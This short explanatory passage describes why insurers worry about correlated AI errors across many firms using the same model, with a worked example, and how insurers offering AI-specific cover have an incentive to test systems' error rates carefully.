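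Insurers are worried partly because AI errors may hit many firms at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing £1 million through an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the firms use the same model and one fault affects them all, it may pay nothing for decades and then owe £1 billion on 1,000 claims in one year. The average cost is £10 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive the second.

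Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors in 2025. These insurers have to estimate how often a system fails before they can set a price, so a firm that wants cover may have to let an outsider test its system. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the error rate, so it has a stronger reason to test carefully than an auditor who is paid the same whether or not the audit is accurate.
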